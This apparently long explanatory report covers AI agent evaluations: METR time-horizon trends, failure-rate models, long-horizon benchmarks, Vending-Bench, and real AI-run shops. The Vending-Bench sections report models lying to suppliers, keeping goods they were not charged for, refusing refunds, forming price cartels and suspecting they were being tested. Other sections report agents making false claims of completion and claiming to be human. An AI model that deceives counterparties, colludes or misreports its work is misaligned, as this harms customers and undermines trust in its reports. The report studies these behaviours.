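The exponential growth continued on these tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication *The Information*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra is at the top of the range that Cotra gave in January and well below the 100 hours guessed in March. Forty hours also roughly fits the trend, since a horizon that started at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months would reach 40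 hours in August.

Faisal also reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Errors in them would leave the doubling time unchanged only if they affected all tasks equally, and the estimates are likely to be concentrated among the long tasks that separate the newest models from older ones. If METR's researchers guessed 40 hours for tasks that really take 20, but got the short tasks right, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, and one of the doublings since February would disappear. They could just as well have guessed too low. Hiring people to do the week-long tasks would show how long they really take, but each attempt would cost a week of a professional's pay.

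In March, Cotra raised a further difficulty with tasks this long. METR doesn't count work that splits into independent pieces as a long task, but a team can write a design document for a month-long software project, divide much of the work into tickets and do many of them in parallel. If most big projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces.

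Cotra thinks splitting long projects into shorter tasks probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Still, going from 40-hour tasks to 400-hour tasks may be easier than going from 4 to 40, though both are tenfold increases. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how many days or weeks a large team would need, which would exclude the work that can be divided among people.

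### Has growth sped up?

METR's three best-known doubling times come from different models and different tasks.

| Published | Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite (170 tasks) | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | 4.3 months | 7 times |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra | TH2, with longer tasks and mostly estimated human times | 3.6 months | 10 times |

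The data support an acceleration around 2024, after which horizons doubled nearly twice as fast as they had over the whole period since 2019. The table suggests that growth has kept accelerating, but the last step is doubtful. In January, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months) on Time Horizon 1.1 for models released since 2024, and 109 days (3.6 months) on the original suite. The November figure is therefore no faster than what METR had already measured for the newest models ten months earlier.

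News reports have made this less clear. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, both say that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months. The headline figure in March 2025 was seven months. A reader who starts from four months would conclude that the pace has hardly changed, while one who starts from seven would conclude that it has doubled.

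A LessWrong post from February 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had been expanding this kind of training from a small base, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a sizable share of their computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

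### Tasks that need judgment

Programs score every task in the earlier suites, and reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. METR was therefore testing agents on the kind of work that their training had improved most. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is harder, because it may take months or years to find out whether the choice was good. According to *MIT Technology Review*, the central question about the chart is how far the gains on checkable tasks carry over to such work. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, which suggests that the gains carry over only in part. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses those figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work.

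METR's November update includes two tests of judgment, chosen because they bear on the automation of AI research. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its work. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The test is demanding because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist cheating and distinguish strong models from weak ones, and a designer may not discover that an evaluation fails at one of these until someone has built and run it.

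The scores improved over time. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's bar is somewhat lower than the standard its own staff would require before adopting a design. Faisal reads the result that way, as promising but not yet usable.

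In the other test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check how good such an argument is, so the standard for a good score presumably came from people too. This makes the result less clear-cut than a failed software task, where the program either runs or doesn't. If human scorers disagree among themselves, some of the gap between models and people may reflect differences in taste.

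Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the Berkeley faculty, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks. Neither of METR's judgment tests produces a horizon in hours, and there are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend. The best evaluation designs went from clearly below the bar to just above it in a year, which could be a one-time improvement or the start of growth as fast as in software. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

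## How success falls as tasks get longer

METR's curve shows how far an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%, and it has an even chance of completing 693.

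### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length in human minutes instead of steps, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work. Success then declines in the way a radioactive substance decays:

chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

As in METR's formula, t is the human completion time and h is the 50% time horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 64% of two-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work in a row.

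The half-life model has only one parameter per agent, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. Ord also judged from charts that the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, and called for a formal statistical comparison.

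### Claude Opus 4.5 and the falling failure rate

The half-life model fit Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the reported one.

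Some of this gap may be noise, because METR had few long tasks and a few failures on short tasks can easily flatten its curve. But Opus 4.5 is only an extreme case of a common pattern. Kwa and colleagues usually found gaps between the two horizons that correspond to ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, all below Ord's 0.32.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

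chance of success = e^(−(t ÷ s)^k)

The number s sets the overall scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. A ratio of 0.09 would need a k of about 0.48, so Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human one. He was "pretty puzzled" that Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents.

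Hamilton also found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar for medium-length tasks, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's.

The failure rate could fall during a task if an agent is most likely to go wrong at the start, by misreading the instructions or choosing a bad approach. Recovering from errors could also improve success on long tasks. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 90% instead of 37%. Agents have improved at this. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a later model, and found that the later one adapted to its mistakes much more and repeated unsuccessful actions less.

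Recovery from mistakes can explain the ratio only if mistakes become easier to repair later in a task, for instance because the agent by then has a working program to test its changes on. An agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten throughout a task has a longer half-life, but its 80% horizon is still 0.32 of its 50% horizon.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The failure rate can also seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 97 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.21, although every task follows Ord's original model exactly. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so its successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

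*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't distinguish between these explanations. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Opus 4.5's ratio is well below a quarter. Hamilton's low values of k therefore don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

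Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, because their outcomes agree more often when tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao used the agreement in METR's data to estimate the failure rate within tasks. None of the main analyses showed this rate clearly falling for any model, and the estimates suggested it was rising for the five models with the longest horizons in METR's original data, including GPT-5.

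That result depends on the first steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps done as a short task. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. The model attempted a 48-step version of each chain eight times, and a version that stopped after 24 steps another eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A similar test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 48 and 96 steps, found a gap of 31.5 percentage points.

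Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. So the assumption fails in at least this case, and the apparent rise in METR's data could simply mean that longer tasks are harder from the start. The arithmetic involved no tools or websites, and nobody has yet run the same test on METR's tasks.

### Making agent tasks longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied the length of tasks that do involve tools. Their test, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions.

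Researchers lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks or extra filters. They lengthened website and robot tasks by joining separate tasks into one. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 three times at each length. On website, operating-system and database tasks, success fell slowly at first and then sharply, with the sharp drop coming after very few additions on websites and later on the other two. On robot tasks, success fell steeply from the start.

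Wang and colleagues take the sharp drops as evidence of "breaking points" that depend on the model and the type of work. But joining tasks would lower success even if the extra length caused no trouble. An agent that completes 60% of single tasks should then complete only 22% of sets of three. Both models date from 2025, so the points where they broke down probably don't hold for the agents of late 2026.

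### What a long test adds to short ones

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate these effects. A long task may have a low success rate because it has more steps, because its steps are harder, or because earlier work makes later steps harder. Their method is to divide the task into stages with checkable results, run the agent on each stage from a correct starting point, and multiply the success rates. The product is the success rate to expect if length adds nothing except more chances to fail. They then compare it with the agent's success rate on the whole task:

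horizon residual = ln(expected success ÷ observed success)

If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does so 10% of the time, about a quarter of the predicted rate, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or 1.41. The residual is zero when the prediction is right and negative when the agent does better than expected, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes or learned from the earlier stages.

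The residual takes many runs to measure precisely. Even 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the whole task would leave a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 10 times worse than expected, by Peng and colleagues' approximation. The starting points can also make the result misleading if they give the agent information it would otherwise have to find, or assume a different solution from the one it would have chosen. Finding the cause of a positive residual takes further experiments, such as clearing the agent's history partway through.

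The paper argues for a position and doesn't measure residuals itself, but it describes experiments that come close to doing so. In ChainSWE, which has 100 chains of software bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These rates are per bug, so the number of bugs in a chain can't by itself explain the drop. In nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663), the same system had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code, so the agents' earlier changes probably hindered them.

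SWE-Milestone shows a larger gap. Agents scored around 80% or more on software milestones attempted separately, but the best score for working through them continuously was 38%. Some of that gap may be the ordinary compounding of each milestone's chance of failure, but nobody has multiplied the separate scores together to check.

### Tests built for long work

Two groups have designed tests in which every task is long. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a faulty climate analysis. A program scores each part of a task, and the task counts as a success if the weighted average of those scores is at least 0.95 out of 1. Runs averaged 239 model turns and 89 minutes, and most had a 90-minute limit. In the current results, which cover 17 models, the best success rate is 28.3%. An earlier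 version covered 15 models, averaged 231 turns and had a best success rate of 15.2%.

In October, largely the same team published a successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which repaired the original tasks, added 31 and doubled the time limit to three hours. In most of the new tasks, the agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering tool from examples of its output. Neither version includes an Anthropic model.

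*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games. Agents work on each task for 12 hours, and the team recorded an average of 57 hours of expert effort per task. During the run, agents can submit work to a hidden grader and use the feedback to improve it. The benchmark reports an agent's best score so far on each task, averaged over all tasks, rather than a success rate.

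| Test | Time per run | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes | Grok 4.5 28.3%; GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 15.2% each; average of 17 models 6.4% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3 hours | GPT-6 Astra 48.1%; GPT-5.6 Sol 41.6%; Kimi K3 22.1% |
| EdgeBench | 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.8 51.3 points; GPT-5.5 48.4; GPT-5.4 39.3; GLM-5.1 37.4; DeepSeek V4 Pro 31.0 |

The rise from 28.3% to 48.1% overstates the progress between the two terminal tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of the 30 new reconstruction tasks but 13 of the other 47, nearly all of which came from the original set. Grok 4.5 also solved 13 tasks in the first test, when it had half as much time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven tasks in the first test and 14 of these 47 in the second, but the extra time and the repairs to the tasks may account for much of that gain.

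None of these tests compares a long task with a matched short one, so a low score could reflect a task's difficulty more than its length. On nine tasks in the newer terminal test, no model scored above 0.2. Eight of the nine involve finding and repairing faults in an analysis, and those faults might be just as hard to find in a 20-minute task.

On 17 tasks, *EdgeBench* compares a continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. Accumulated work helped the agent here, but it seems to have done harm in ChainSWE. Feedback is a likely reason for the difference, because an *EdgeBench* agent can find out that a change made things worse and go back to its best version. The scoring also hides some harm because it uses the best score so far, which can't fall.

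Over all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 points after two hours and gained only 12 more over the next ten. Extra time also brought poor returns in the newer terminal test, where the third hour accounted for 51% of the cost (at list prices, without discounts for repeated text) but only 21% of the solutions.

### How long runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues sort the failures in HORIZON into seven types. One run can show several of them, and an early mistake of one type often leads to another.

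| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in the bowl that doesn't match, the robot uses the one that does |
| False assumption | The agent invents a name and email address for a form, despite instructions not to |
| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
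| Forgetting | After a long search for a new product, the agent puts a refurbished one in the basket |
| Accumulated error | One table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
| Memory limit | Figures from the top of a long page drop out of the context window before the agent needs them |

Wang and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where an agent can still see an instruction but no longer acts on it, from reaching the memory limit, where the agent can no longer see the text. A larger context window would directly help only with the second problem. In *EdgeBench*, extending Opus 4.8's window from 200,000 to a million tokens raised its average score on 42 tasks by 4.4 points after 12 hours. The agent could keep notes in files with either window, so notes did not fully make up for the smaller one.

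Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks. Their totals only partly support this, because forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures. A language model sorted the failures by type. On 40 failed runs, it agreed well with a human, and better than two human experts agreed with each other, which suggests that the types are somewhat hard to tell apart.

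In the first terminal test, 79% of failures were timeouts. The average score in these runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, so few agents were close to finishing. Slow responses can also cause timeouts. In the newer test, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step and completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours, although it needed fewer steps per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol. With a one-hour limit, it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

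Some agents damaged work they had already done. The newer test measures each run's score every 30 minutes, and 65 runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where a bad move can be impossible to undo. Far more runs kept improving without ever succeeding.

Agents also stopped too early. In the first test, 19% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the agent stopped by itself. In 14 runs the score was at least 0.75, so the agent had done most of the work and missed what remained. Seven models did this on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left.

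The newer test checks every claim of completion and lets the agent continue if the claim is wrong. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes, and in runs it never solved, it made an average of 24 claims. Across all models, 92% of claims came in runs that never passed. A wrong claim carries little penalty, so agents may have made some of these claims more to get their work checked than because they were confident it was finished. Outside a test, there is usually no hidden grader to reject wrong claims, so the person who assigned the work would have to check each one.

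## Tests of sustained operation: simulated and real businesses

Most agent tests end when the agent submits its work. Running a business, however, means ordering stock, setting prices and answering email day after day, and a bad order in March may not cost anything until May. Researchers have therefore put agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, to find out whether they can keep an operation running.

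### Running a simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, made each job in Vending-Bench easy so that a failure would point to trouble staying on course rather than a lack of skill. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. If it can't pay the fee ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent uses a search engine to find popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. Overnight, GPT-4o writes a reply on behalf of each real wholesaler, using facts about the company from the web. The agent places an order by naming the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach its storage space a few days later. The agent then instructs a second agent, which stands in for a person on site and can fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

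The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For every product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which sets how much sales change with price. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.20, which is 10% above the reference price, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 a day. If the drink costs $1.20 wholesale, the daily profit still rises, from $8 to $8.50. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise. The agent sees none of these numbers and has to work out good prices from what sells.

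The score in this first version is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

### The breakdowns of 2025

Each model ran the business five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, o3-mini $907, Gemini 1.5 Pro $594 and GPT-4o $335. The one person who tried it finished with $844, but got through fewer simulated days than many of the agents and so had less time to earn.

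Runs of the same model varied widely, which the averages don't show. Sonnet's net worth grew in three of its five runs, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days.

Many of the collapses began when the agent wrongly assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods were due later that day. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent then declared the business closed instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime, and it answered every later prompt to continue by saying that the business was dead.

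Other runs failed less dramatically. One o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages writing that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool that does so. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, and cut the notice period from 30 days to one second. Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had given up noticed, hundreds of messages later, that a delivery email had come after its attempt to restock, and it began selling again.

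A full memory does not explain these failures. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its own memory was full. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

Sonnet's collapsed run also shows that the scoring could reward an agent for giving up. Each run was limited by number of messages, so an agent that stopped using its tools also stopped the simulated clock and the fees. Sonnet had paid only $24 in fees when it gave up, and its $476 beat the average for GPT-4o, which sold 258 items per run.

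### Version 2, the Arena and the newest scores

Andon Labs fixed this in Vending-Bench 2 by running every model for a full simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. An agent that does nothing now runs out of money after 250 days. The score is the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count. The agent's instructions include this scoring rule, and the harness has better tools for notes and reminders.

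The business is also harder to run. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, and even honest ones expect to haggle. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs took these problems from the real vending machines it operates.

Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and may undercut each other, trade or cooperate, but each is scored separately.

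The table combines the leaderboard with scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The Gemini 3 figure is older and comes from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

| Model | Average balance after a year, running alone | Share of the top score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 93% |
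| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 60% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 35% |

OpenAI's models lead clearly, and no Google model was in the top ten before the September additions. Anthropic's newer models have not done better than its older ones. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 entered the ranking in 12th place, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5.2 bargained weakly, and it never qualified for wholesale discounts because it placed only small orders.

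In four Arena games between the three models that were new in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three made less than they had in the solo test, where Grok had beaten Opus by $1,300. In the Arena, Grok finished slightly behind Opus. An Arena score depends on which other models are playing, so scores from different line-ups can't be compared.

Andon Labs doesn't build any of these models, so the scores are not self-reported, but it isn't disinterested. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs' main business is testing models for the leading AI companies before release.

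### What the balance measures

Backlund and Petersson acknowledged that their score has no defined upper limit. They would consider the test solved when models reliably exploit the rules of the simulation and get similar results from run to run. For version 2, Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure from $206 a day for 302 days rather than measuring how a person did over the year.

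The best score has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month, while METR's time horizon grew exponentially. These trends are compatible because one vending machine has a limited number of customers, and a model that is twice as capable by some other measure need not earn twice as much.

Small differences between models mean little. The leaderboard gives Opus 5 a balance of $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 $10,937 ± $1,181, each averaged over five runs, so the $245 gap could easily be luck. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is much less likely to be. More runs would help, but they are expensive. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. The score doesn't deduct these fees, but a real business would have to pay them, which would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

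It is also hard to tell from a total why an agent did well, a criticism that *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, makes of tests of this type. Andon Labs reads run records to find out why. In these records, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers.

Some models lie when they bargain. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested and not received. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie saved 35 cents per can. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window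 at the time or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games and broke 11 truces with competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. In other simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, an earlier model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

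Lying can clearly bring in money on this test, but a model can do well without it. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score of all, never lied in Andon Labs' tests. Some evidence does suggest that the test rewards dishonesty. Andon Labs subtitled *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", and Opus 5.5, which considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, earned less than Opus 5. But an agent running alone has no competitors to collude with, so refusing to collude can't explain Opus 5.5's lower solo score.

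The agent is told that only its final balance counts, and the simulation stops at the end of the year. A real shopkeeper who refused every refund would have to deal with those customers, and possibly a court, the following year. A high balance therefore shows that an agent can pursue a goal for thousands of steps, but the records of what it did are more useful for deciding whether to let it run a real shop.

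新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was in a test. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. This is contamination, meaning that a test's contents have reached the model through its training data or a search. Fable 5.2 still didn't score well, but its behaviour is harder to interpret, because an agent that thinks its suppliers are fake may treat them differently from real ones.

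### Real shops

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

The real shop run by Claudius lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees had talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and that for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula, so it leaves out customers' haggling for discounts, one of the things that hurt the real shop most.

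For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable. Anthropic changed the models and the organisation at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

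A similar pair of agents did much worse in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. They started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters deliberately manipulated the shopkeeper agent into giving away its whole stock. The reporters were presumably more determined than most customers, but anyone who opens a shop to the public has to expect a few people like them.

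Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with sales of more than $14,000. Agents made every business decision, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the machines and helped with orders when an agent asked, for a fee. Needing people to restock a machine is not evidence of poor judgment, but help with an order may hide a failure, for instance if the agent could not get through a supplier's checkout page. Judging how independently the agents ran the shops would require a log of each request for help and the reason for it. The sales figure does not show profit because it leaves out the cost of the goods and the help.

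Andon Labs has since tested agents in larger premises. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over a café, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported brisk trade two weeks later. In San Francisco, a reporter who visited the company's AI-run shop in September found no customers and mounting losses, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reports cover one shop each, in different cities and with different goods, so they provide very little evidence about which agent is better.

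*Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, comes closer to a controlled test. Faisal (2026) describes it in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, payment processing, web hosting, email and a browser. They could not approach strangers to make sales, and within 24 hours they had to deliver something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

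All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up the results for each one on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page.

| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first by profit, although it sold nothing. It lost the least because it spent the least, including only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. The same flaw made Sonnet's collapsed run in 2025 look better than it was. A longer test would probably reduce the problem, because 77 hours is very little time for a new company to find customers.

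GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the Vending-Bench simulation, but its successor made no sales when running real businesses. In Vending-Bench, the business and location are already chosen, and the formula guarantees that a well-stocked machine with sensible prices will sell. The real businesses, by contrast, needed a product that people wanted and a way to reach those people. The losses suggest that this is harder, at least within three days.

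In the AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, several agents pursue goals on the open web for weeks instead of running a business. Each agent has its own computer, the public can watch, and AI Digest writes up what the agents do. The agents affect one another and websites change as they work, so nobody can rerun a week with one model swapped for another. This makes the project better suited to revealing unexpected behaviour than to ranking models.

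### Waiting for something to happen

Many of the 2025 vending runs collapsed because the agent did not wait a few hours for a delivery. Waiting is a large part of many jobs, but most tests leave it out because their environments change only when the agent acts. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at Microsoft, tests waiting directly. It has ten imitation web applications, such as email, a calendar and a stock-trading site, in which events happen on a schedule regardless of what the agent does.

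The 100 tasks each last up to ten minutes by default. In 38, the agent only has to watch for an event and report it, such as a share price reaching $520. Another 42 also require it to act, for example by opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a suitable job when one appears. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. Without these 20, an agent could pass many of the watching tasks by always reporting success just before the end.

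Maldaner and colleagues compared two ways of waiting. With a "sleep" tool, the agent pauses for a number of seconds it chooses, then looks at the page again. With a "wait for" tool, the agent describes an event in words. Ordinary software then compares the page's text with its earlier state once a second and calls the model only when something new appears. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models, including those from a version of the test run at quarter speed.

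| | Sleep, 10 minutes | Wait for, 10 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes | Wait for, 40 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

Agents with the sleep tool often paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and each new look at the page added to the cost. In the 40-minute version, they failed mostly because they stopped too early. GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped and reported that it had checked and not found what the user wanted, although the task was to keep looking until it appeared. The reaction times cover only successful runs, so they leave out events that an agent missed because it had stopped.

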